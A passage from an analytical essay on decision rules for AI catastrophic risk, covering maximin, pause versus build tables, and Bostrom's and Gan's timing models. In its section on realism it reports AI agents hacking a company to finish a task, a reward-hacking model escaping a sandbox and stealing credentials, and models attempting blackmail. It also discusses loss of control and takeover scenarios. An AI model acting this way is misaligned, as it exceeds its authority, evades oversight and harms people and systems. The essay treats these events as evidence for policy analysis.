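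One way to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe is to count similar events, as car insurers do. Forecasters have compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, with animal extinctions and with accidents that killed many people, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these comparisons helps estimate the chance of building superintelligent AI or losing control of it. Another way is to calculate the probability from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop.

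That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor show why a good record isn't a reason to trust it on rare disasters. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to tell with 95% confidence which is better. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate the danger of extinction ten-thousandfold and still have an excellent record on elections and wars.

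They also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. They leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof is on those who want restrictions.

A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because people can check who predicts AI progress accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for forecasts of milestones such as test scores, but object to extending that trust to forecasts of extinction.

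In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson argues that they draw the wrong conclusion. He points out that governments have long regulated dangers they couldn't quantify, such as pandemics and climate change. He thinks policymakers can follow maximin when a new technology carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe that nobody can calculate, and he calls AI "a prime example". On this view, if the estimates are unreliable, AI meets the first condition.

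Tokson then defends the estimates. He divides the danger into three parts: people build AI more capable than themselves, they fail to align it with human interests, and it wipes them out. Each part has precedents. Computers already beat people at chess, one AI system that was supposed to sort data learned to delete it instead, and humans have driven many less intelligent species to extinction. An analyst can estimate the three probabilities and multiply them.

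The multiplication is correct if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, but it can magnify disagreement. Suppose one analyst chooses 80%, 40% and 30%, and another chooses 30%, 10% and 5%. The first gets about 10% and the second gets 0.15%, and both can cite the same precedents.

Tokson claims that the risk from advanced AI is substantial, but also that estimates of it are too unreliable for ordinary cost-benefit analysis. These claims are compatible if rough estimates can show that the danger isn't negligible but can't show how large it is. Otherwise, estimates good enough to support the first claim would also be good enough for cost-benefit analysis. Applying a credibility threshold and then maximin relies on estimates in the same limited way. Tokson seems to mean something like this, since he calls the risks "genuinely uncertain" and says people can estimate them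 only roughly. But he then can't treat the figure of 10% as a measure of the danger.

A bigger problem is that Tokson's argument supports precaution in general better than it supports maximin. His example of a good first step is SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models, and which the governor vetoed later that month. Such requirements might lower the chance of extinction without ruling it out, and maximin doesn't support measures of that kind. Tokson also sensibly admits that regulation might be unjustified if the benefits it prevents are larger than the harms, but maximin leaves out that comparison.

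Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development, which they say are likely to increase the risk of extinction. A reader of their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor also want policies to be helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. By that standard, a government could never pay for a precaution whose only benefit was to prevent extinction, however cheap it was.

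The dispute is partly about who has the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor start from the freedom of developers, so they count missing evidence against restriction, whereas Hansson puts the burden on developers because he starts from everyone's right not to be exposed to risk. Better forecasts might narrow the disagreement about the danger, but they wouldn't show who should have that burden.

### Which outcomes are bad enough

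Gardiner's condition about unacceptable outcomes is the easiest for AI to meet. Human extinction is plainly unacceptable. A permanent loss of human control probably is too, because people could never correct what the AI systems did next. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

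People who permanently lost control of a benevolent AI would have no remedy if it stopped being benevolent, even if life under it might be pleasant until then. If engineers can instead shut a system down after a week of damage, the seriousness of losing control depends on how much damage the system did.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how likely it was that, by 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median expert said 62%, and the median superforecaster said 70%. Countries survive disasters of this size, and governments already use ordinary safety law and cost-benefit analysis for them. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, more than 800 million people, would be unacceptable by almost any standard, even if the survivors eventually recovered. The experts thought this far less likely, even if AI progressed rapidly.

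Many of the harms that researchers worry about most don't qualify either. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% of researchers thought the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Cybercrime, job losses and wider inequality can ruin individual lives, and a government should act on them, but it can adjust its policies as it learns more.

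Authoritarian rule is harder to classify. The median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, at least two of today's eight largest democratic economies will become authoritarian by 2040. People have often overthrown authoritarian governments, so authoritarian rule would be unacceptable in the relevant sense mainly if AI surveillance made it permanent. Several smaller harms could also combine into an unrecoverable collapse, as Kasirzadeh fears, and the combination would then meet the condition even though each harm separately would not.

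### Whether the catastrophe is realistic

For years, the evidence that AI might escape human control came mainly from theory and laboratory tests. In the summer of 2026, about 700 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) at OpenAI hacked into the AI startup Hugging Face to solve a problem, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Senators from both parties questioned OpenAI about the breach.

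Anthropic has seen similar behaviour in controlled experiments. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* describes one in which the company trained a model in an environment that let it exploit weaknesses in its reward system. In later cybersecurity tests, the model broke out of a simulated sandbox (an environment meant to contain it), stole credentials and attacked infrastructure while trying to complete its task. In other simulations, models have tried blackmail.

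These events support the second part of Tokson's argument, which concerns the failure to align AI with human interests. The OpenAI incident is especially useful evidence because it affected a real company and so cannot be an artefact of a simulation. It also shows that many agents can act outside their authority at the same time.

But hacking a company to solve a problem is a long way from killing everyone or taking permanent control. To do either, an AI system would have to defeat people trying to stop it, keep itself running without human help, and have some reason to do so. The incident is weak evidence for any of these. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, but he says the risk from today's models is low. He worries about future systems because researchers don't yet have a plan for aligning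 superintelligence.

Sceptics also want a clearer account of how the killing would happen. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, who used to work on safety engineering at OpenAI and is now the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, says that scientific claims must be falsifiable. One common scenario is an engineered plague. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, compares making a virus to building a Lego model without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the whole model. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project answers that a much smarter AI could trick a human into building and releasing the virus.

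Larsen has described a possible mechanism but hasn't shown that it would work. Xing has given good reasons why one route is difficult with today's knowledge, but the dispute is about a system that would know more than today's scientists. Sceptics can't test superintelligence to show that it would fail, and those who fear it can dismiss almost any obstacle by assuming the AI is clever enough to overcome it. For the realism condition to exclude anything, a government has to limit what people can assume about such a system.

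In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and further research could show whether it is. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the question. Nuclear war isn't speculative in this sense, since more observations are unlikely to show that it can't happen.

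"AI as Normal Technology" argues that ordinary business caution will remove dangerous systems early. For example, a robot that stole paperclips because someone had asked for them "as quickly as possible" would never get a more important job. A deceptive system might behave well until it had power, but the paper treats deception as an engineering problem that developers can address by examining a system's internals, using other AI systems to detect deception and keeping several layers of defence.

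The OpenAI incident counts somewhat against this optimism, because agents at a leading developer took serious unauthorised actions outside the company before anyone stopped them. It also fits the prediction that warning signs will appear while the damage is still limited. Whether developers fix the underlying problem or only the particular fault matters more than the incident itself.

A speculative risk can still be realistic. Before the final measurements, a collision with YR4 was a credible worst case, and astronomers were right to take it seriously. By Hopster's criteria, an AI catastrophe has a partly understood mechanism and some experimental support, and it involves a kind of system that often surprises its makers, but it has no precedent and experts don't agree about it. In October 2026, the publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers whether a self-improving system could plausibly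 pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% called this very plausible, 33.3% somewhat plausible and 7.8% not plausible at all. The sample is small, and a "major risk" could mean many things, but asking about plausibility suits this condition better than asking for a percentage.

The lawyers Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) require less evidence. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI because scientists, though they disagree about its probability, generally agree that it isn't zero. Manson's objection to acting on a mere possibility applies to this argument. The theory and experiments are a better reason to take superintelligence seriously.

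### Whether people would care about what they gave up

The condition that people care little for the gains is the hardest to meet, because the abilities that make superintelligence dangerous might also make it useful. A system that could outthink every scientist might cure cancer or create enough wealth to end poverty. Hardly anyone is indifferent to gains this large, and Sunstein doubts the case for using maximin for AI mostly because of them.

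Whether people can have a good enough life without superintelligence depends on their circumstances. Somebody with good health, political freedom and a comfortable income may feel no need to risk them for more. But the cautious option guarantees much less to a woman dying of an incurable disease or a family that can't afford food. In Rawls's original position nobody knows whether they will turn out to be that woman, so a guaranteed minimum that is acceptable only to the lucky isn't satisfactory.

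Kaufman's reading of the minimum helps a little here. People might say they won't risk humanity's survival or its freedom to govern itself for any improvement in health or wealth. But this is close to Aldred's version of the condition, so Harsanyi's continuity objection applies to it too.

A more promising answer is that holding back superintelligence would sacrifice only the benefits it would add. People would keep today's AI and could go on improving medicine by other means, so some of the gains would arrive anyway. The gains from superintelligence may also arrive slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor note that electricity took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics, because owners had to redesign their factories around it. They cite an August 2024 study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

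If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, holding back the most advanced models for a few years might sacrifice less benefit than people imagine, though they don't draw that conclusion themselves. Their argument also gives reason to expect the danger to develop more slowly. Somebody who expects superintelligence to transform medicine within a few years can't use their figures to show that a delay would sacrifice little.

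Surveys suggest that people care about the gains, although many would give some of them up. In the AI Impacts survey, 34% of researchers were most optimistic about faster-than-current AI progress over the next five years, 29% about the current pace and 34% about slower progress. In Cybernews's poll, nearly 40% wanted to slow the most advanced systems, yet 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) describes a survey of American national security professionals, supported by the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause on advanced AI in 2023. Most of them thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. They were weighing the value of leadership against the danger, which is different from not caring about leadership.

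Failing this condition doesn't mean that governments should let companies build superintelligence. Suppose a safe superintelligence would be worth +5,000 on the scale of the deploy/hold table, holding is still worth +20, and extinction is worth −1,000,000. Then *G* is 4,980 and *L* is 1,000,020, so deploying has the higher expected utility only if the chance of extinction is below

4,980 / (4,980 + 1,000,020) ≈ 0.5%.

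The gains are far too large to meet the second condition, yet everyone in the middle half of the 2024 survey would hold off on deploying. Their reason would be that extinction is so much worse than a cure is good, which is ordinary expected-utility reasoning. The figures are invented, and someone who valued the gains at +50,000 would deploy at any risk below about 4.8%. The case for restraint therefore still depends on a judgement about probabilities, and Narayanan and Kapoor say no one can justify those numbers.

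### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor would avoid much of this calculation by making society better at withstanding harm. They call this resilience, and contrast it with nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on open models. *AI as Normal Technology* divides resilience into four groups of measures:

- protecting the institutions that help a society absorb shocks, such as a free press;
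- preparing for better policy, for example by funding research and hiring technical experts in government;
- building defences that would help whatever AI turns out to be, including early warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers;
- spreading AI widely, through competition and open models, so that defenders have it too.

The case against restriction is that it concentrates power in a few companies and creates single points of failure, since one leak can undo a policy that relies on keeping a model secret. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan add that open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions gain little time unless governments keep tightening them. Nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even though it could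 rely on controlling enriched uranium, and AI has no similar physical bottleneck.

Kapoor and Narayanan also give encouraging examples. Freely available software has for years found security flaws far faster than any human can, and defenders adopted it to repair their own systems. To guard against biological attacks, governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which helps whether or not the attacker uses AI. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early years of internet security were painful, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended.

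The first three groups are attractive under almost any decision rule because they cost relatively little and reduce several dangers at once. Some also improve the worst case of an attack, which most safety tests cannot do. Resilience can make a cyberattack or an epidemic less damaging, but it cannot bring about recovery from extinction or a permanent loss of control. It helps against those outcomes only if the early warnings and defences prevent them.

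The fourth group also conflicts with their own advice. They want policies that do no harm if the assumptions behind them are wrong, yet they concede that open models could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change course, but nobody can recall a model once people everywhere have copied it. Under maximin, a government that considered an uncontrollable superintelligence a credible possibility would not adopt these measures.

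AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. If the paper is right, governments have less time to build defences, and restrictions that gain even a few months would be more valuable.

### A verdict on each condition

| Condition | Restricting present systems | Holding back superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure probabilities | Partly met | Met |
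| Unacceptable outcomes | Mostly not met | Met by extinction and permanent loss of control |
| Realistic outcomes | Met by serious accidents and attacks, but not by extinction | Met, though not by a wide margin |
| Little concern for the gains | Not met | Not met by a permanent ban, and doubtful for a delay |

Companies and governments can count many of the common harms from present AI systems, such as fraud, and improve their estimates as cases accumulate. They can't do this as well for rare events like the OpenAI attack, so the first condition is partly met. Extinction would be unacceptable, but there is little evidence that today's models could cause it, and a country could survive most of the harms they could plausibly cause. People already use these systems for work and research and would miss them. Maximin therefore doesn't give governments a reason to regulate present AI, though they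 have other good reasons to do so.

Superintelligence is a closer case. Nobody has a sound method for estimating the danger, the worst outcomes are as bad as any could be, and the theory and the incidents together make those outcomes credible. But maximin also requires that the gains given up matter little, and a permanent ban, at least, fails that condition. A temporary delay has a better chance of meeting it because it only postpones the gains, though people who die during the delay would never receive them.

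AI systems could also move quickly from the first column to the second. Hubinger calls the risk from today's models low, while Christiano thinks people could lose control irreversibly in the very near term. A government that waits for each new model to prove dangerous may find out too late, so it should decide in advance what evidence would lead it to put a system in the second column.

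## Comparing building AI with pausing it

A temporary delay to superintelligence comes closer to meeting Gardiner's conditions than a permanent ban does, provided the delay itself is safe. The deploy/hold table included that assumption, since holding had a value of +20 in every outcome. Critics of a pause think it could also end in catastrophe. If they are right, a government trying to avoid the worst case faces a possible catastrophe whether it builds or pauses.

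### How a pause could end badly

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Many would mostly waste time or money. But a pause might also leave the world exposed to a disaster that advanced AI would have prevented, let a less careful developer take the lead, or be followed by explosive improvement in AI.

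Bostrom thinks that a superintelligence with the right aims could help people avoid wars and counter engineered diseases. He expects the other dangers to humanity to grow as new technologies appear. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) give rough figures for those dangers in *The Economics of p(doom)*. With only natural threats such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, humanity could probably expect to last at least a few hundred thousand years. Nuclear and biological weapons might make that ten or a hundred times shorter. If the expected lifespan is 10,000 years, the chance of extinction is 0.01% each year, so a ten-year pause would carry a risk of about 0.1% and a century's pause about 1%.

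Growiec and Prettner think AI without a guarantee of good aims would probably cut the expected lifespan to only decades. They add that AI could make the other dangers worse, for example by designing pathogens. These judgements are about as hard to check as the estimates of AI risk. Still, someone who opposes a short pause because of the other dangers has to think they are far more likely to cause extinction than these judgements imply. Bostrom's better argument is that AI systems just short of superintelligence might spread the ability to make bioweapons, so a pause at that stage would keep the world in an unusually dangerous period.

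The worry about a less careful developer has more support. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. The follower gets about 81% of its initial progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and this help shrinks as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops completely. If the follower keeps racing, some rules that slow the leader lower the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raise the chance for the world, because the follower can catch up just when the systems are most capable.

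This is evidence against a long pause by one country, but a joint pause would avoid the problem if both sides kept to it. The model also isn't evidence that rivals are more reckless, because Gan assumes that the follower learns only half as much from its safety research as the leader does.

The last worry about a pause is that companies might keep buying chips while they stop training stronger models, which would build up unused computing power, called an overhang. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of computing power. Under these assumptions, companies would have about 1,000 times as much computing power after a five-year pause, and research could restart about 32 times as fast.

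Demand for chips would probably fall if nobody could use them to train better models, so the true jump might be smaller. A government could also limit the speed of the restart. In Gan's model, a company that has waited a year needs only an eighth of its computing power, instead of half, to develop AI at the normal pace. It can use the rest for safety research, which makes the restart safer. This remedy would fail in a case Bostrom describes, where the pause lasts until people can run a superintelligence on consumer hardware, because no government could easily enforce a speed limit then. The overhang is therefore a stronger argument against pausing for decades than against pausing for a year or two.

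### A table with a catastrophe in each row

The deploy/hold table needs a third column to include a disaster that a pause would fail to prevent. The numbers are again invented, and the two catastrophes are equally bad:

| | AI is safe | AI is catastrophic | Another catastrophe is coming that only AI would prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | +100 | −1,000 | +100 |
| Pause | +20 | +20 | −1,000 |

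Maximin can't choose, because the worst outcome is −1,000 either way.

Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the second-worst outcomes when the worst are equal, then the third-worst if those are also equal, and so on until there is a difference. The second-worst outcome is +100 for building and +20 for pausing, so a government following leximin builds.

Building AI is also the better choice under minimax regret. The largest regret from building is 20 − (−1,000) = 1,020, if AI turns out to be catastrophic. The largest regret from pausing is 100 − (−1,000) = 1,100, if the other catastrophe happens.

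Now suppose the government knows enough to put the risk from AI between 1% and 10%, and the risk of the other catastrophe between 0.1% and 1%. Maxmin expected utility, which ranks options by their lowest expected utility over these ranges, favours pausing. At a 10% risk from AI, building is worth 100 − 1,100 × 0.10 = −10. At a 1% risk of the other catastrophe, pausing is worth 20 − 1,020 × 0.01 = 9.8.

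Leximin and minimax regret favour building for almost the same reason. The two catastrophes are equally bad and cancel out, so only the difference between +100 and +20 matters. Both rules therefore settle a question about human extinction on the basis of 80 units of ordinary benefit, even though AI may be ten times as likely as the other danger to cause extinction. Maxmin expected utility accounts for that difference in likelihood, but it requires a defensible range of probabilities.

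Small changes to the inputs reverse most of these answers:

| Change | Maximin | Leximin | Minimax regret | Maxmin expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Tie | Build | Build | Pause |
| The other catastrophe is slightly less bad (−900) | Pause | Pause | Pause | Pause |
| The risk from AI is at most 5% | Tie | Build | Build | Build |
| The risk of the other catastrophe may be as high as 5% | Tie | Build | Build | Build |
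| A rival builds the same AI during the pause | Tie | Build | Build | Build |

The second row matters because most nuclear wars and pandemics would leave survivors. For anyone who thinks so, and thinks an AI catastrophe would leave none, all four rules recommend pausing. But it is odd that the recommendations of maximin and leximin depend on such a small difference. If the other catastrophe were at −1,001 instead, both would recommend building.

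The last row shows why rivals matter more than the other catastrophe. If rivals build a dangerous AI anyway, pausing gives up the benefits without preventing the catastrophe. With the original probabilities, maxmin expected utility still favours pausing if the chance of this is 10%, but favours building once it exceeds about 19%.

Gardiner's principle doesn't settle the choice in the three-column table, since neither option guarantees an acceptable minimum. A supporter of pausing could reply that the third column isn't realistic. The catastrophe in it has to be credible, and so does the claim that only AI would prevent it. Nuclear war is clearly credible, but there is no established account of how a superintelligence would stop one, or of why nothing else could. Hansson's demand for symmetry means that people who reject stories about AI takeover as too speculative can't accept an equally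 speculative story about AI rescuing humanity. Without the third column, maximin favours pausing again.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom thinks +20 is far too high a value for life without superintelligence, so his main argument for building it doesn't need a third column. Disease, ageing and other causes kill about 170,000 people a day, and everyone alive now will die within a few decades. Some writers compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom compares it to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. The operation may kill the patient at once, but without it the patient will soon die, and if it succeeds the patient gains many healthy years.

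His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, the yearly chance of death would be about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

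(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means when *x* is below about 97%.

The result depends on the assumption that superintelligence would make lives very long. If it added only 20 years, raising life expectancy to 60 more years, the limit would drop to 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the limit would be 67%. Even 33% is far above what most people would call an acceptable risk of extinction.

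Bostrom then allows people to wait while safety research lowers the danger. Each year of waiting saves some people from an AI catastrophe but lets others die of ordinary causes. His model has a yearly chance of death *m*₀ before the launch (1/40) and *m*₁ after it (1/1,400). The risk from AI starts at *p*₀ and shrinks at a continuous rate *r*. The best time to wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

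or no time at all if this comes out negative. Here is what the formula gives for a few cases:

| Chance of extinction if launched now | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

A short wait removes most of the danger if research is very fast, but hardly helps if it is very slow. When the risk falls by only 1% a year, launching immediately is the best choice under the formula even at a 69% chance of extinction.

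This version overstates the harm of short delays. A constant yearly death rate of 1/40 gives the right average lifespan, but it also means that 2.5% of people die in the first year. The 170,000 daily deaths come to about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the world's population. Most people die of ageing later than the model assumes, so fewer would die during a short delay. With the actual death rate, a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year justifies a wait of about 11 years, compared with eight months in the table. The best wait would be somewhat shorter than 11 years, because the death rate would rise as the present population aged. The correction doesn't affect the choice between launching now and never launching, which depends only on the averages.

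In the fuller models, people wait longer if they care less about the distant future, because most of the extra years are far away. But if life after the launch would be much better, impatience becomes a reason to hurry. People also wait longer if each extra year of life is worth less than the one before. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. The amount of caution he takes from studies of health choices is enough to reject that coin flip, but if we treat the lifespans of 40 and 1,400 years as certain, it lowers the acceptable risk only from 97% to about 93%. Giving extra weight to the worst off generally favours an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

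The most useful addition divides the wait into two periods, before and after a system capable of superintelligence exists. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest in the first weeks or months after that point, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. He expects progress to slow as they finish the easier work. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If researchers can also test the system, he recommends basing the launch date on the results, launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting longer if it keeps failing.

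### Who agreed to the operation?

Unlike a patient who chooses surgery for herself, whoever launches a superintelligence chooses for everybody. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before a launch. He also doubts that people have the preferences the model assumes. He expects that an ordinary person, asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, or even 1%.

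Häggström also objects that the model counts only people alive today. This surprised him, because Bostrom's earlier work stressed the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Extinction would prevent all of those lives, while a ten-year delay would prevent very few. Bostrom acknowledges the restriction and leaves the wider view for later work. He also says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Häggström thinks this lets Bostrom retreat to a modest claim whenever someone challenges the bold one. That criticism seems partly fair. The paper states its limits clearly, but it also offers practical advice, which a politician is more likely to remember.

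Another objection is that the simple model permits what almost everyone would call mass murder. In a footnote, Bostrom says that *x* could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Suppose a machine would certainly kill 96% of people and give the other 4% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. The average is then 0.04 × 1,400 = 56 years, which is more than 40, so the model recommends switching the machine on.

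If a lottery chose the victims of the massacre, each person would have a 4% chance of a very long life and a 96% chance of death, the same odds as in a gamble on superintelligence with a 96% chance of extinction. A defender of the gamble therefore can't distinguish it from this massacre by saying that the gamble gives everybody the same chance, whereas a massacre kills some people for the benefit of others. The massacre would be less bad in one respect, since some people would survive to continue the species. So anyone who rejects the lottery because they object to the averaging should also be suspicious of the gamble. Hansson's rule would exclude both, because a higher average doesn't justify exposing a particular person to a risk. A healthy 20-year-old can complain that she has been made to bear the risk of an older person's operation.

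### Is ageing a catastrophe?

A supporter of Bostrom could answer that doing nothing is also a catastrophe. If each year of delay leads to 62 million deaths, its toll is about the same as that of the Second World War's deadliest several years combined. On this view, the cautious option does not guarantee an acceptable minimum, because everyone who takes it dies.

Ageing is a great loss, and a government that wants to delay a cure has to count the resulting deaths against the delay. But ageing differs from extinction in ways that matter to maximin and catastrophe-avoidance principles. When people die of old age, others survive to raise their children, finish their work and perhaps cure ageing later, which nobody can do after extinction. Growiec and Prettner similarly argue that people can partly hedge against their own deaths by having children, which may be why humanity should accept a lower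 risk of extinction than the risk of death individuals accept for themselves.

Ageing is also one of the best-measured dangers. Insurers know the chance that a man of 60 will die this year, so deaths from ageing should be weighed by their probability and give no reason to use a special rule for deep uncertainty. If a government treated every death as a worst case, every option would lead to a worst case, and the government could not use maximin to choose between them.

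Someone who cares only about how many years existing people get will see extinction as much the same loss as individual deaths, except that it happens to everyone at once. For that person, Bostrom's calculation is roughly the right kind. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether anything else is at stake, such as future generations or the survival of what people have built.

### What economists' models of pausing assume

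Growiec and Prettner ask a question much like Bostrom's and get a very different answer. They imagine a planner who can accept or refuse AI. If the planner refuses, the economy grows at 1.75% a year. If the planner accepts and the AI has the wrong aims, everyone dies immediately. Otherwise, the economy grows at 30% a year forever and the danger is over. With their preferred assumptions, the planner accepts AI only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%.

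That figure depends heavily on how much people value extra wealth. The model uses a number, θ, for how quickly the value of more consumption declines. If θ is above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling that no amount of wealth can break through:

| How quickly extra wealth loses value | Highest acceptable chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| θ = 1 (each doubling of consumption is equally valuable) | 45% |
| θ = 1.5 (the preferred value) | 0.28% |
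| θ = 2 | about 0.001% |

These figures use a discount rate of 3% a year. Growiec and Prettner cite studies in which most people's choices imply a θ above 1, but they admit that nobody knows whether choices about money reveal how much risk of extinction humanity should accept.

The result is also sensitive to how much people are assumed to consume today. The model measures consumption as a multiple of what a person needs to survive, and the published results fit only if people today consume about 47,000 times that amount, which looks more like a figure in dollars. At that level, people are so close to the ceiling that AI can add almost nothing. If we set today's consumption at 50 times subsistence, the same formula with θ = 1.5 gives an acceptable risk of about 9%. So 0.28% is not a solid estimate, but the general lesson that rich people should risk little to become richer still holds.

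Bostrom's 97% is so much higher than Growiec and Prettner's 0.28% mainly because he counts extra years of life as the benefit, while they count extra consumption. They acknowledge that the gamble would look better if AI also reduced other causes of death. A government therefore has to decide what it expects superintelligence to provide before it can choose between the two models.

The other models instead address whether a pause would work. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* considers two promises a regulator might make. One is a ceiling on the monthly danger, and the other is a deadline that keeps any advance from coming more than 12 months late, so that a rival can't catch up. Most of the inputs come from the AI Futures Project. At full speed, AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing the top human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose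 control of it. Gan stresses that these figures describe a scenario and are not estimates.

The key unknown is how much protection safety research buys. The scenario's standard value is that a month of research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later danger. If the true value is less than 57% of that, no rule can keep both promises. If it is at least 69%, the following plan can:

1. The company spends a year using all its computing power for safety research.
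2. It then develops AI at the normal pace, a year late. Because its computing power has grown, an eighth of it is now enough for this.
3. It puts everything else into safety research until the end.

At the 69% level, the plan lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8%. Customers would get no service for 30 months and would lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. Few companies could survive that without public money. Better evidence about safety research would make a version with smaller losses possible. At the standard value, 7.5 months of preparation would be enough, and customers would lose about 4% of the five-year value.

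This method resembles maxmin expected utility because the regulator makes only promises that hold at every value it can't rule out. The method is also just as sensitive to where the range of those values ends.

Gan's model also leads to a different conclusion from Bostrom's about when to pause. Under its standard assumptions, an early month of safety research is worth more than a late one because it makes all later development safer. From about month 16 of the 18, an extra month of pausing at the usual level of safety research adds more danger than it removes, because the company is already operating a very dangerous system and little development remains for the new knowledge to protect. In Bostrom's models the danger comes at launch, so waiting with the finished system is safe except that people keep dying of ordinary causes. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents suggests that a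 system can do harm before its developer decides to release it. However, much of what researchers learn from weak systems may not apply to strong ones. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge stops being useful, the best time for a year's pause in Gan's model moves to about month nine.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan examines how long two rival countries could sustain a pause. Either could secretly resume development, and the other would have to discover this in time to respond. Because both keep acquiring chips, a cheater could advance faster the longer the pause has lasted. At the start, the lagging country would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader paused, but after two years it would need only 5.7. Once this catch-up time falls below about 6.9 months, the burden of the inspections needed to deter cheating outweighs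 the agreement's benefit to one of the countries. In Gan's example, this happens 18.9 months into the pause.

| Change to the example | How long the agreement can last |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both countries do matching safety research and can verify it | 25.5 months |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 months |
| Inspections cost twice as much | It fails from the start |

If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much inspection. Gan assumes the values that each country places on winning and on safety, so the exact months mean little. An agreement that also limited chips would remove the main cause of the decay. But the example is a reason to doubt the AI Futures Project's plan for a five-year pause, unless inspection becomes much cheaper or faster. It also makes the other catastrophe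 in the three-column table less important. At 0.01% a year, humanity would face about a 0.03% chance of extinction from other causes during a 32-month pause, which is far too little to reverse the choice under maxmin expected utility.

### Slowing down without stopping

Building at full speed and stopping completely are both extreme choices, and a government could instead slow down on conditions. Suppose that careful development costs 10 of the 100 units of benefit, lowers the top of the range for AI risk from 10% to 3%, and leaves the world exposed to a 0.05% chance of the other catastrophe in the meantime. Its lowest expected utility is then

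90 − 1,090 × (0.03 + 0.0005) ≈ 57,

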